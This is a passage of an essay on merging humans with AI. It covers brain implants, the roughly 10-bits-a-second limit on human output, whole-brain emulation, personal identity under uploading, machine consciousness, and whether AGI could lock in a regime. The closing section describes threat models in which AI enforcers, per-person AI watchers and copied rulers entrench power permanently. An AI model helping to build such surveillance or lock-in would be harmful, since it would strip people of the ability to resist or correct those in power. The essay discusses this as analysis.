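The best published results come from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, with wires that come out through the skin. When he tries to speak, software estimates which speech sounds he intends, and a language model turns them into likely words. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer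 interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and he works full time.

He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct when they first appeared, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct. Error rates were much lower in formal tests, where he repeated sentences from a screen. The table compares those tests with earlier ones and with attempts to decode inner speech, in which people only imagine saying the words. The two earlier results appear in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants.

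| What the person does | People | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to speak (2023) | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Tries to speak (2023) | 1 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Tries to speak aloud (2026) | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Mouths words silently (2026) | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Imagines speaking | 3 | 50 | Self-paced | 14–33% |
| Imagines speaking | 2 | 125,000 | Self-paced | 26–54% |

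*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports the results for imagined speech, from an experiment that included the man in Card and colleagues' study. The decoder got 14% of his imagined words wrong when choosing from 50 words, but under 1% of the words he tried to say when choosing from 125,000. Implants are therefore much better at detecting attempts to move the mouth than at detecting words a person merely thinks, which is what people who want to merge with AI usually have in mind.

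Speed has also not improved steadily, because researchers trade it for accuracy and a larger vocabulary. One system starts producing a synthetic voice about a second after the person tries to speak. It reached 91 words a minute with a set of 50 phrases but only 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

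Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects figures on Neuralink that come mostly from the company itself. The company counted 21 participants in January 2026, more than the roughly one dozen in Oreskovic's report. It has opened trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. It claims that several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the same range it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, and that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. It also claims to have seen no serious harm from the device. No regulator has approved the device for general use.

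The cursor figures are hard to compare with published ones. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits a second in their participant, whose electrodes were in a speech region of the brain. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse, well below Neuralink's figure, so the result depends heavily on the test. The same experiment is discouraging for Ball's hope that devices outside the skull may be enough, because the Brainfingers device, worn on the head, reached less than a tenth of the mouse's rate.

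In October 2026 Neuralink showed something closer to a merger. A participant who can no longer speak imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on xAI's Grok model carried it out on his computer, according to Tesla Mag. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. But Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these are prototypes tested with one person, and that Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability. The agent also works separately from him once it has the instruction, and someone who can speak gets the same result by talking to a phone.

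All of these devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away. Someone who can't speak gains enormously from 56 words a minute, but an average typist manages about 51, and ordinary conversation is about 160. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to be faster than her own voice by enough to justify brain surgery, and none of these results comes close. Patients might still accept more than restoration. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, a retired surgeon who lost much of his language to a stroke says he wants to talk effortlessly with his family again. When the researchers asked whether he would also accept superhuman abilities, he cheerfully said yes.

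Ultrasound, the method Merge Labs has chosen, is at an earlier stage. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) surveyed hundreds of studies. They found that ultrasound research has mapped language areas and tested whether the method is feasible, but has not established a way to decode what a person is saying. Several of these researchers work for a company called Uploading Inc, so they have no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

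Writing information into the brain is harder still. Speech implants only read from it. Devices that stimulate the brain can reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease or produce simple sensations, but that is very different from adding a thought. Surgeons have also implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people to send them images from a camera. A 2024 paper by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reported that, after decades of work, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had left the business.

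Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that skills pose a further problem. A pianist's brain has adapted to her hands, hearing and muscles through years of practice. Even if a surgeon could copy her brain activity into a beginner with different hands, the beginner would still have to learn to use it. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up learning, but that instantly uploading skills is unlikely to be possible. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to upload.

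### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour of nearly every kind runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Their estimate contradicts an assumption behind Musk's argument for implants, that people think much faster than they can speak or type.

Zheng and Meister's main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An average word has about five characters, so she types about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Her rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister leave out how hard she hits the keys and how often she blinks, since neither changes the text.

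Slow fingers could explain that result, so they also looked at tasks that mainly require perception and memory. In one competition, players inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected his cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards reached 17.7 bits a second, and another who memorised ones and zeros for five minutes reached 4.9. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that perception and movement are so well matched that neither the fingers nor the voice can be much of a bottleneck.

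Some of the figures they collected are higher than ten bits a second: 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and up to 50 for recognising objects. Ten is therefore only a rough estimate. But even if the true limit were 50, a perfect interface would let a fast typist express herself only five times as quickly, far short of the millionfold gain Kurzweil forecasts.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that much more goes on in our minds than we can express. They suggest it arises because a person processing 10 bits a second could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all at once. But people follow one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second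 with an implant, so a telephone would work as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, told the New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, measured 10 times a second. This is a fair objection to a claim about the whole nervous system, and it might matter for controlling a robot body. It matters less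 for merger, because people don't need to send an AI their posture in order to think with it.

Jiang raises a more relevant doubt, which is that all the measurements come from people who used their bodies to answer, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. He considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question. He also expects diminishing returns from better implants, because detecting a brain state is different from learning what a person wants to communicate. An implant might pick up a word she is considering and will reject, or one she has just read. A system that waits for her to confirm the word runs at her speed, while one that doesn't wait may be faster but will act on things she hasn't decided. Buterin wants interfaces so that people can keep steering AI, which only the slower kind of system allows.

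The 10-bit estimate is also a poor measure of how valuable human thought is. A mathematician who works on a conjecture for a year and then announces that it is true has conveyed about one bit, but her thinking was worth far more. This doesn't help the case for implants, though, because a faster connection would have saved her almost none of the year.

### People and AI in teams

Even a slow human partner would be worth having if she improved the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan explains that combinations did best when people were better than the AI at the task, and when the task was creating something rather than making a decision.

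Suppose an AI system gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and a less accurate doctor reviews its answers. She corrects five of its ten mistakes but also wrongly overrules nine of its 90 correct answers. Together they get 86 right, so the patients would have been better off with the AI alone. A brain implant wouldn't solve this problem, because a faster connection to the system wouldn't help her know when to trust it.

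The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used AI far weaker than today's. Later results are mixed. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR judged that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's researchers were probably progressing much faster with AI than they would have without it, but that the most important contributions still required the researchers.

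This is good evidence that people and AI can make a strong team, but it comes from a period in which each can do things the other can't. Chess shows how that period can end. In the 2000s, a competent player with a laptop could beat grandmasters and much more powerful computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves their moves and may well spoil them. The merger account depends on people remaining useful partners even to a superintelligence.

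### Emulation

Whole brain emulation would remove the speed limit, because no part of the person would be left running at biological speed. If her emulation ran 1,000 times as fast as her brain does, her five hours of thinking would take 18 seconds. At that speed 10 bits a second would become 10,000. (Whether the emulation would be her is a separate question.)

Memory is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or tens of terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The difficulty is measuring the connections and working out how the neurons behave.

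Researchers have made progress on the first part. In 2024 a large collaboration published a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections, for the brain of an adult fruit fly. The map contains about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar or cleans its antennae. In 2025 another group published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and recordings of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and over a million times the volume of the piece of mouse cortex.

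Bigger scans wouldn't be enough to emulate a human brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A map of connections leaves out much of what matters, such as how strong each connection is, which chemicals affect it and how it changes as the animal learns. To emulate a particular person, researchers would have to capture these details accurately enough to preserve her memories and judgement, while a company that builds AI needs only a system that works.

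Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if we include overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Their report covers the technical problems and doesn't discuss whether an emulation would be conscious or keep someone's personality. A field this small could grow quickly if investors took an interest, but AI companies already have far more staff and money, and they increasingly use their own products to speed up their research.

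Emulation will therefore probably arrive after superintelligence unless AI progress slows sharply. A superintelligence might develop it for us, but people would have to live through the transition before they could join the machines, and what happened to them in the meantime would depend on the machines' goals. Even after being emulated, a person might fall behind again. She could think faster and copy herself, but she would still have a mind that evolved to control a body and follow one line of thought at a time. An AI designed without those constraints might do more with the same computers. To keep up, she would have to keep redesigning her own mind for as long as AI continued to improve.

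## Would merged or machine successors continue humanity?

Whether humanity would continue through merged or machine successors depends on three separate questions: whether a present person survives, whether the resulting being is conscious, and whether its life has value even if nobody survives as it. Survival can be unclear even when the change is gradual. A woman who kept redesigning her mind to match the machines might eventually wonder whether she was still the same person. The answers to the three questions can also differ. If a man dies and his identical twin lives happily for another forty years, the twin is conscious and has a good life, but the man has not survived. If someone uploads a woman and then tortures her for a century, she may well have survived, but her life is terrible.

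### One brain, replaced and copied

Philosophers often test theories of survival on imaginary cases. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. They replace another 1% each month until, after 100 months, the whole brain is silicon. In a second case, they instead scan Dave's original brain, which destroys it, and run two identical copies on computers. We can assume for now that everyone who results from either procedure is conscious.

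On a bodily view, a later being is you if it has your body or is the same organism as you, whatever has happened to your memories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most people who hold such a view think we are organisms and that a brain transplant would only move an organ, as a liver transplant does. They could treat Dave's circuits like an artificial heart and conclude that he survives as long as his body stays alive. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain must conclude that Dave is gone by the end. Both would agree that neither copy is Dave, because he died in the scanner.

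On a psychological-continuity view, a later being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and intentions through the right chain of causes. Dave then survives the replacement, since his psychology carries on throughout. The two copies are more difficult. Each inherits everything from Dave, but he can't be both of them, because one person can't be identical to two. The usual solution is to add that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Dave would then survive if the surgeons ran one copy and die if they ran two, which is a strange way for a second success to turn out. If copying counts as continuity, even a harmless scan would kill him once somebody ran the copy, although he would get up from the scanner feeling fine. (Some philosophers avoid this by claiming that two people shared Dave's body all along, like two roads that run together before they fork.)

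Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to shape this debate, thought people were wrong to worry about whether identity is preserved. *The Unimportance of Identity* argues that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts and experiences, as a nation's existence consists in people living together in a territory. Once we know everything about Dave's body and mind in month 50, there is no further fact to discover about whether he is still Dave. Parfit imagines a range of operations that replace different percentages of a person's cells all at once. If there were a sharp boundary between survival and death, replacing a few extra cells would determine whether the person survived. Nobody could find that boundary by experiment, because whoever woke up would believe he was the original.

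In Parfit's view, what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically continuous with you, and both of Dave's copies are continuous with him in this way. Parfit accepted this even for a case in which a scanner leaves him alive but dying, while a replica on Mars will live for another forty years. He describes his prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival" (Parfit, 1987). Many people find this very hard to believe, and Parfit himself says that the replica will feel nothing when the dying original has his heart attack.

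The table also includes a closest-continuer view, on which Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him.

| View | Replaced over 100 months | Scan destroys brain, one copy | Scan destroys brain, two copies | Harmless scan, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | Survives while his body lives | Dies | Dies | Survives as the original |
| Same living brain | Dies at some stage | Dies | Dies | Survives as the original |
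| Psychological continuity without branching | Survives | Survives, if copying counts | Dies | Dies, if copying counts |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Survives as the copy | No clear answer, since the copies tie | Survives as the original |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues twice |

On several of these views, gradual replacement is more likely than copying to preserve a person, but the difference is hard to defend. Chalmers gives an argument for each side. If a man called Dave gets up from a harmless scan and meets his copy, the copy seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how killing Dave could make the copy him. On the other hand, if Dave survives having his brain replaced over 100 months, he should also survive it over a few hours or minutes. Instant replacement is only a small step further, and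 it is very close to destroying his brain and starting a copy. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he himself would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. In that survey, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. A 2020 version asked about uploading directly, and 54% chose death and 27% survival. Some who chose death may have doubted that the upload would be conscious, rather than that it would be the same person.

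The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses this uncertainty to make a practical argument against uploading. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will keep biological people healthy for a very long time, so someone who uploads would risk death for a fairly small gain. This is good advice for a healthy person with many years ahead, but it doesn't apply to someone who is already dying or who, like Altman, plans to have his brain uploaded only after his death.

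All of these procedures aim to leave Dave's mind as it was, but people who merge with machines want to change theirs. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. But even then, the direct connections between the first stage and the last can disappear. If every upgrade preserved 99% of a woman's remaining original memories and traits, about 37% of the originals would be left after 100 upgrades and 0.004% after 1,000. Strad, a recent graduate who finds the idea of merging comforting, admits that over a long enough period the difference between evolving and being replaced could seem trivial.

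### Would a silicon brain feel anything?

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with chips to argue that a silicon copy of the brain would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He first supposes the opposite, that the finished silicon brain feels nothing. Consciousness must then either vanish at one step or fade over many. If it vanished at one step, swapping a single neuron for a chip could switch off a person's entire experience, and swapping it back could restore it. Chalmers argues that this would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know.

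Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series that ends in a silicon brain. If consciousness faded along the way, Joe could watch basketball players in bright red and yellow and experience only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Because his brain still functions exactly as it did, he would judge the colours to be vivid and say so. He would be rational and paying attention, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the silicon brain is conscious too.

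A further argument concerns what the experience would be like. Suppose the silicon brain saw blue where the original saw red. Somewhere along the series, replacing a tenth of the brain or less would change the colour enough to notice. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth alongside the neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but he would never notice, because his thoughts and reactions would stay the same.

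These arguments apply only to machines that reproduce the brain's organisation in fine detail. An emulation might qualify, but a language model is organised very differently, so a person could accept Chalmers's arguments and still think that no language model will ever be conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacement of neurons with chips from the patient's point of view. As the chips spread, the patient finds that he is going blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horrified thought would have to occur somewhere. His remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely didn't mean that the chips were having the thought. The reply is convincing unless thoughts can change while everything the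 brain does stays the same, a possibility Searle would probably have resisted because he believed that brains cause minds.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks we can't tell by reasoning alone whether chips can support consciousness. She proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a small part of someone's brain with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience has gone missing. But a chip that perfectly replicated the neurons' function would produce the same answer they would have, whether or not the experience was still there. If the patient did report a loss, the chip might be faulty. Someone who doubts that chips can be conscious also has little reason to trust a report that chips helped to produce.

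The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that no silicon part could perfectly replace a neuron, because the signals neurons send can't be separated from the living activity of using energy and maintaining themselves. Chalmers replies that if silicon can't do what neurons do, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. This protects the principle, but if Seth is right, the principle doesn't support the hope of uploading a mind to silicon.

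A programmer could also simulate the neurons' metabolism. Whether that would help depends on whether consciousness is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or like computing, which a simulated computer really does. Chalmers thinks it is like computing, while Seth thinks it is bound up with being alive.

A subtler reply grants that the swap is possible. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen assumes that the boundary between conscious and unconscious is vague, and that conscious brain activity works as a whole rather than as a sum of parts. Joe's colours would then not dim one by one. He would go from conscious to unconscious through a stage at which there was no definite answer as to whether he was conscious, so he would never be both clearly conscious and clearly mistaken. Mogensen considers the second assumption the weakest part of this reply. If it is false, the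 sceptic has to accept either Joe's enormous mistake or a sudden blackout. Chalmers's conclusion looks more plausible than either, at least for a silicon brain that works as well as he imagines.

### Assessing the AI systems that exist

Researchers need other methods for current AI systems, since nobody made them by copying a brain. The most common is to list the features that scientific theories of consciousness require and check whether a system has them. Global workspace theory, for example, requires a shared space that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used this method and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time. But they concluded, in a sentence Mogensen quotes, that if the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, "conscious AI systems could realistically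 be built in the near term". They published a revised account of the method in 2025.

In January 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published a statistical model that weighs evidence from many competing views of consciousness. The results were evidence against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but they were not decisive, and the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger. More recent systems could score differently, and the results of any such model depend on how much weight its makers give each view.

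Seth's objection, which he set out again in 2025, is more fundamental. If only living things can be conscious, a checklist of functional features can't show that a machine is conscious. Seth and supporters of the checklists could therefore agree on every detail of how an AI system works and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

Asking the systems whether they have experiences doesn't help much, because developers train them on text in which people describe their own feelings and then train them further in how to talk about themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to get around this problem by artificially activating a concept inside a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This is evidence of a limited, unreliable ability to detect internal states, but a system might have that ability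 without having any experience.

A survey published in 2025 asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median estimates were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make these researchers experts on consciousness, but specialists in consciousness have no agreed theory of it either. Machines could therefore take over before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

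### Rich and uninhabited

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with great wealth and extraordinary technology but no conscious beings to benefit from them. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Such a society could look successful from outside, with busy factories, rapid scientific progress and spacecraft leaving for other stars.

Bostrom has also described how competition could eliminate conscious experience without anyone wanting it to. An uploaded worker might replace the part of her mind that does arithmetic with a cheaper program that has no experience. If this saved money, she might next replace the part that plans, and then the part that judges other people. Uploads who insisted on doing everything with their own minds might enjoy it, but they would produce less than their competitors and gradually lose ground. The pressure would be severe in an economy like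 the one Hanson describes, where wages fall close to the cost of running a computer.

This outcome is bad under most moral theories. It might be a triumph by Jezos and bayeslord's standard, the capture of free energy, and that is a good reason to reject their standard.

### Whose welfare, and whose relationships

Suppose instead that the successors are conscious and happy. On an impartial view, a happy year in a machine's life is worth as much as an equally happy year in a human's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that biology limits how long people live, how much joy they feel and how many children they have, and that machine minds might escape these limits. On the impartial view, a world full of such machines could therefore be far better than the present one.

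Impartiality doesn't automatically favour replacing people with machines. Killing people would still be a loss, and machines could use almost all of the Sun's energy while leaving Earth its sunlight. But a strict total utilitarian would want that sunlight used for digital minds too if this increased total wellbeing. On Bostrom's estimate of how many digital minds a star could support, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough for about half a million of them for every person now alive. To justify letting people keep it, an impartial view has to include a claim to go on living that greater total wellbeing can't override, such as a right not to be killed.

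Partial views give extra weight to particular relationships. If someone offered to exchange a woman's son for a happier boy, she would refuse, and few people would think her unreasonable. She can believe that both boys matter equally and still have a special reason to protect her own son, which the other boy's happiness doesn't cancel. Many people feel something similar about their friends, their communities and humanity as a whole, so for them replacing humanity would be a serious loss even if the successors had better lives. The forum writer who preferred human descendants to a "better" AI successor took this kind of view.

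Bernard Williams, one of the best-known defenders of loyalty to humanity, imagined fair-minded and benevolent aliens who concluded that things would go better without human beings. He thought the right response to people who agreed with the aliens would be to ask which side they were on. Critics object that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind. This objection is powerful against mistreating conscious machines because they aren't human, but much weaker against a woman who wants her children to live.

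On partial views, the difference between merger and succession also matters more than the difference between flesh and silicon. A woman whose husband had gradually replaced his brain with circuits would probably still love him, but she might not feel that way about a stranger's machine, however admirable. After a few centuries, people might have close ties to many machines, and partiality would then give them reasons to protect those machines too.

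### Should anyone want to be posthuman?

Agar's moral case against radical enhancement would apply even if uploading were perfectly safe. He accepts moderate improvements but objects to raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He argues that much of what people value depends on the kind of creature they are. Runners admire someone who trains for years to finish a marathon in under three hours because they can imagine what it took. If an engineered body covered the distance in ten minutes, they would have much less to identify with. A radically enhanced person might similarly stop caring about her old friendships and ambitions. Agar allows that a posthuman's life might be good for the posthuman, but thinks this gives people today little reason to want such a life for themselves.

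This loss is real, but people accept similar losses when they grow up. A six-year-old girl may love games that will bore her at thirty, but nobody thinks she should stay six. Agar can reply that the adults around the girl already live the kind of life she will grow into and can tell her about it, whereas nobody can tell us what it is like to be posthuman.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to critics who fear that enhancement would destroy human dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, meaning a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worried that if dignity no longer belonged to humans alone, some people might lose the moral status they have now. Bostrom answers that moral status isn't a fixed quantity,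 and that Western societies have extended it to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone else.

The bioethicist Leon Kass predicted that mastery over human nature would make people like the contented, shallow characters of *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that most of those characters are less capable than people today, because their rulers deliberately stunted them. The novel is therefore a warning about what powerful people might do with enhancement technology, and a poor guide to what people would become if they chose their own enhancements.

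Other critics expect posthumans to enslave or slaughter everyone else. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't. This offers some reassurance about mild enhancements, but the comparison doesn't extend to posthumans millions of times more capable than other people. Bostrom treats a being that could take over the planet as a separate case, and says its creator would have to ensure it had humane inclinations.

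In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai to treat dignity as an excellence that beings other than humans can have. According to The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Kolnai would almost certainly have opposed the transhumanist programme, and the essay Bostrom borrowed from gives ample grounds to doubt the programme's wisdom. Kolnai's opinion doesn't refute Bostrom, who can adopt his definition without accepting all his beliefs. Bostrom's defence doesn't refute Agar either, because even if a posthuman's life were full of dignity, Dave might still have no good reason to give up his own life for it.

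### What each account needs

The merger account depends on people surviving the merger, because its main attraction is that people alive today take part in what comes next. If survival requires the same body, a person could survive getting implants but not being uploaded. If Parfit is right, a copy is about as good as the original, so people have less reason to insist on slow replacement. His view also blurs the line between merger and succession, because what matters to him comes in degrees, and a mind after a thousand upgrades might have little more connection to the original person than a stranger does.

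Succession requires successors whose existence is valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to survive. Faggella includes this value in his definition by requiring consciousness, while Sutton's four steps would lead to the same conclusion even if the machines felt nothing. The case for consciousness is stronger for emulated people like Hanson's than for the machines AI companies are developing, because Chalmers's argument covers only emulations. Even if the successors were happy and conscious, an advocate would have to explain why people alive now should accept being replaced instead of living alongside them.

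Expansion can be useful even if machines aren't conscious, since robots could build settlements that protect people from an asteroid. But expansion for its own sake doesn't ensure that anyone benefits, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would spread just as quickly if nobody aboard or at home felt anything. If there were a 10% chance that software can be conscious, someone who cared only about the expected number of conscious lives would still fill space with digital minds, because far more of them would fit than biological people. That person would accept a 90% chance of a universe with no conscious life. Settlers could avoid that gamble by also keeping a biological population around each star, which would use only a tiny share of the star's energy.

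## Does a short early period fix the long-run future?

If settlers fill a galaxy with digital minds, their descendants might decide a thousand years later that this was a mistake and change it. The first decision settles the long-run future only if later generations can't reverse it or never want to. Nearly all past empires, laws and religions have changed enormously within a few thousand years, so anyone who thinks decisions made around the arrival of AI will last for millions of years has to explain what would be different.

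The most detailed explanation is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. It defines a feature of the future as locked in when uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A regime can therefore be locked in even if its rulers could change it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

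### How an institution could outlast its founders

If a government that already dominated the world wanted to keep its constitution forever, its first problem would be that later officials would read the text differently and couldn't ask the founders what they meant. With AGI, the government could store a whole mind that understood the founders' intentions and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

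Digital storage can preserve such a mind almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about one time in 3,400. With five copies it is wrong about one time in 100,000, and with nine about one in 80 million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the government would also spread them around the world.

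A working mind has to learn about the world, and learning may alter its values even if the original is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting AI officials to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. The institution could also forbid arguments that might change minds, which would preserve values that wouldn't survive reflection. Preventing value drift is the least certain part of the case. It requires solving the alignment problem, at least for AI of about human level, and Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

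Human rulers also die, and their successors often want something else. Someone who uploaded himself would avoid this problem, and MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. However, longer life alone might add little to a ruler's time in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. If a ruler has a 3% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 1% chance of dying, he lasts 25 years on average. Removing the risk of death raises that only to 33 years, because rivals can still overthrow him.

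AI enforcers would suppress the rivals. Regimes fall when soldiers refuse to shoot or generals change sides, and an army of aligned machines would do neither. If machines did all the essential work, citizens couldn't bring the government down by striking either. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI watcher to every person. At their 2022 price of $10 an hour for roughly a brain's worth of computing, that would cost about $88,000 per person a year, or some $700 trillion worldwide, about seven times what the world then produced. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the bill would be $7 trillion, which a much richer world could easily afford. MacAskill thinks a dictator could design a population that sincerely supported him, and so might not need watchers.

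These arguments show that lock-in may be feasible if a dominant institution wants it, but they provide much less evidence about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

### The arithmetic of survival

An order with a 1% chance of collapsing in each century lasts 100 centuries on average, because the average is 1 divided by the chance. If the chance falls tenfold, the average span grows tenfold, but the chance of lasting a very long time grows by far more than tenfold.

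| Chance of collapse per century | Average span | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 years | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 37% |
| 0.001% | 10 million years | 90% |

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which corresponds to the third row. The risk should be lower for an AI civilisation, since it could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact. An order could therefore last a very long time despite natural disasters, and most of the danger to it would come from rivals and mistakes.

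When nobody knows the true risk, the average lifespan of an order can be a misleading guide to how long it will probably last. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an order faces a 1% risk of ending each century, and a 10% chance that the risk is only one in a million per century. Its expected lifespan is about 100,000 centuries, but it will most likely end within a few hundred centuries. Almost all of the expected lifespan comes from the small chance of near-perfect stability, so lock-in could matter a great deal even if it is unlikely.

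A regime need not be this stable at first. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. If each period carries a 10% risk of failure, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The outcome depends on whether the rulers learn to prevent collapse faster than new threats appear.

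### What historical cases can show

People have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives the example of the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But most attempts to make a regime permanent have failed, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years.

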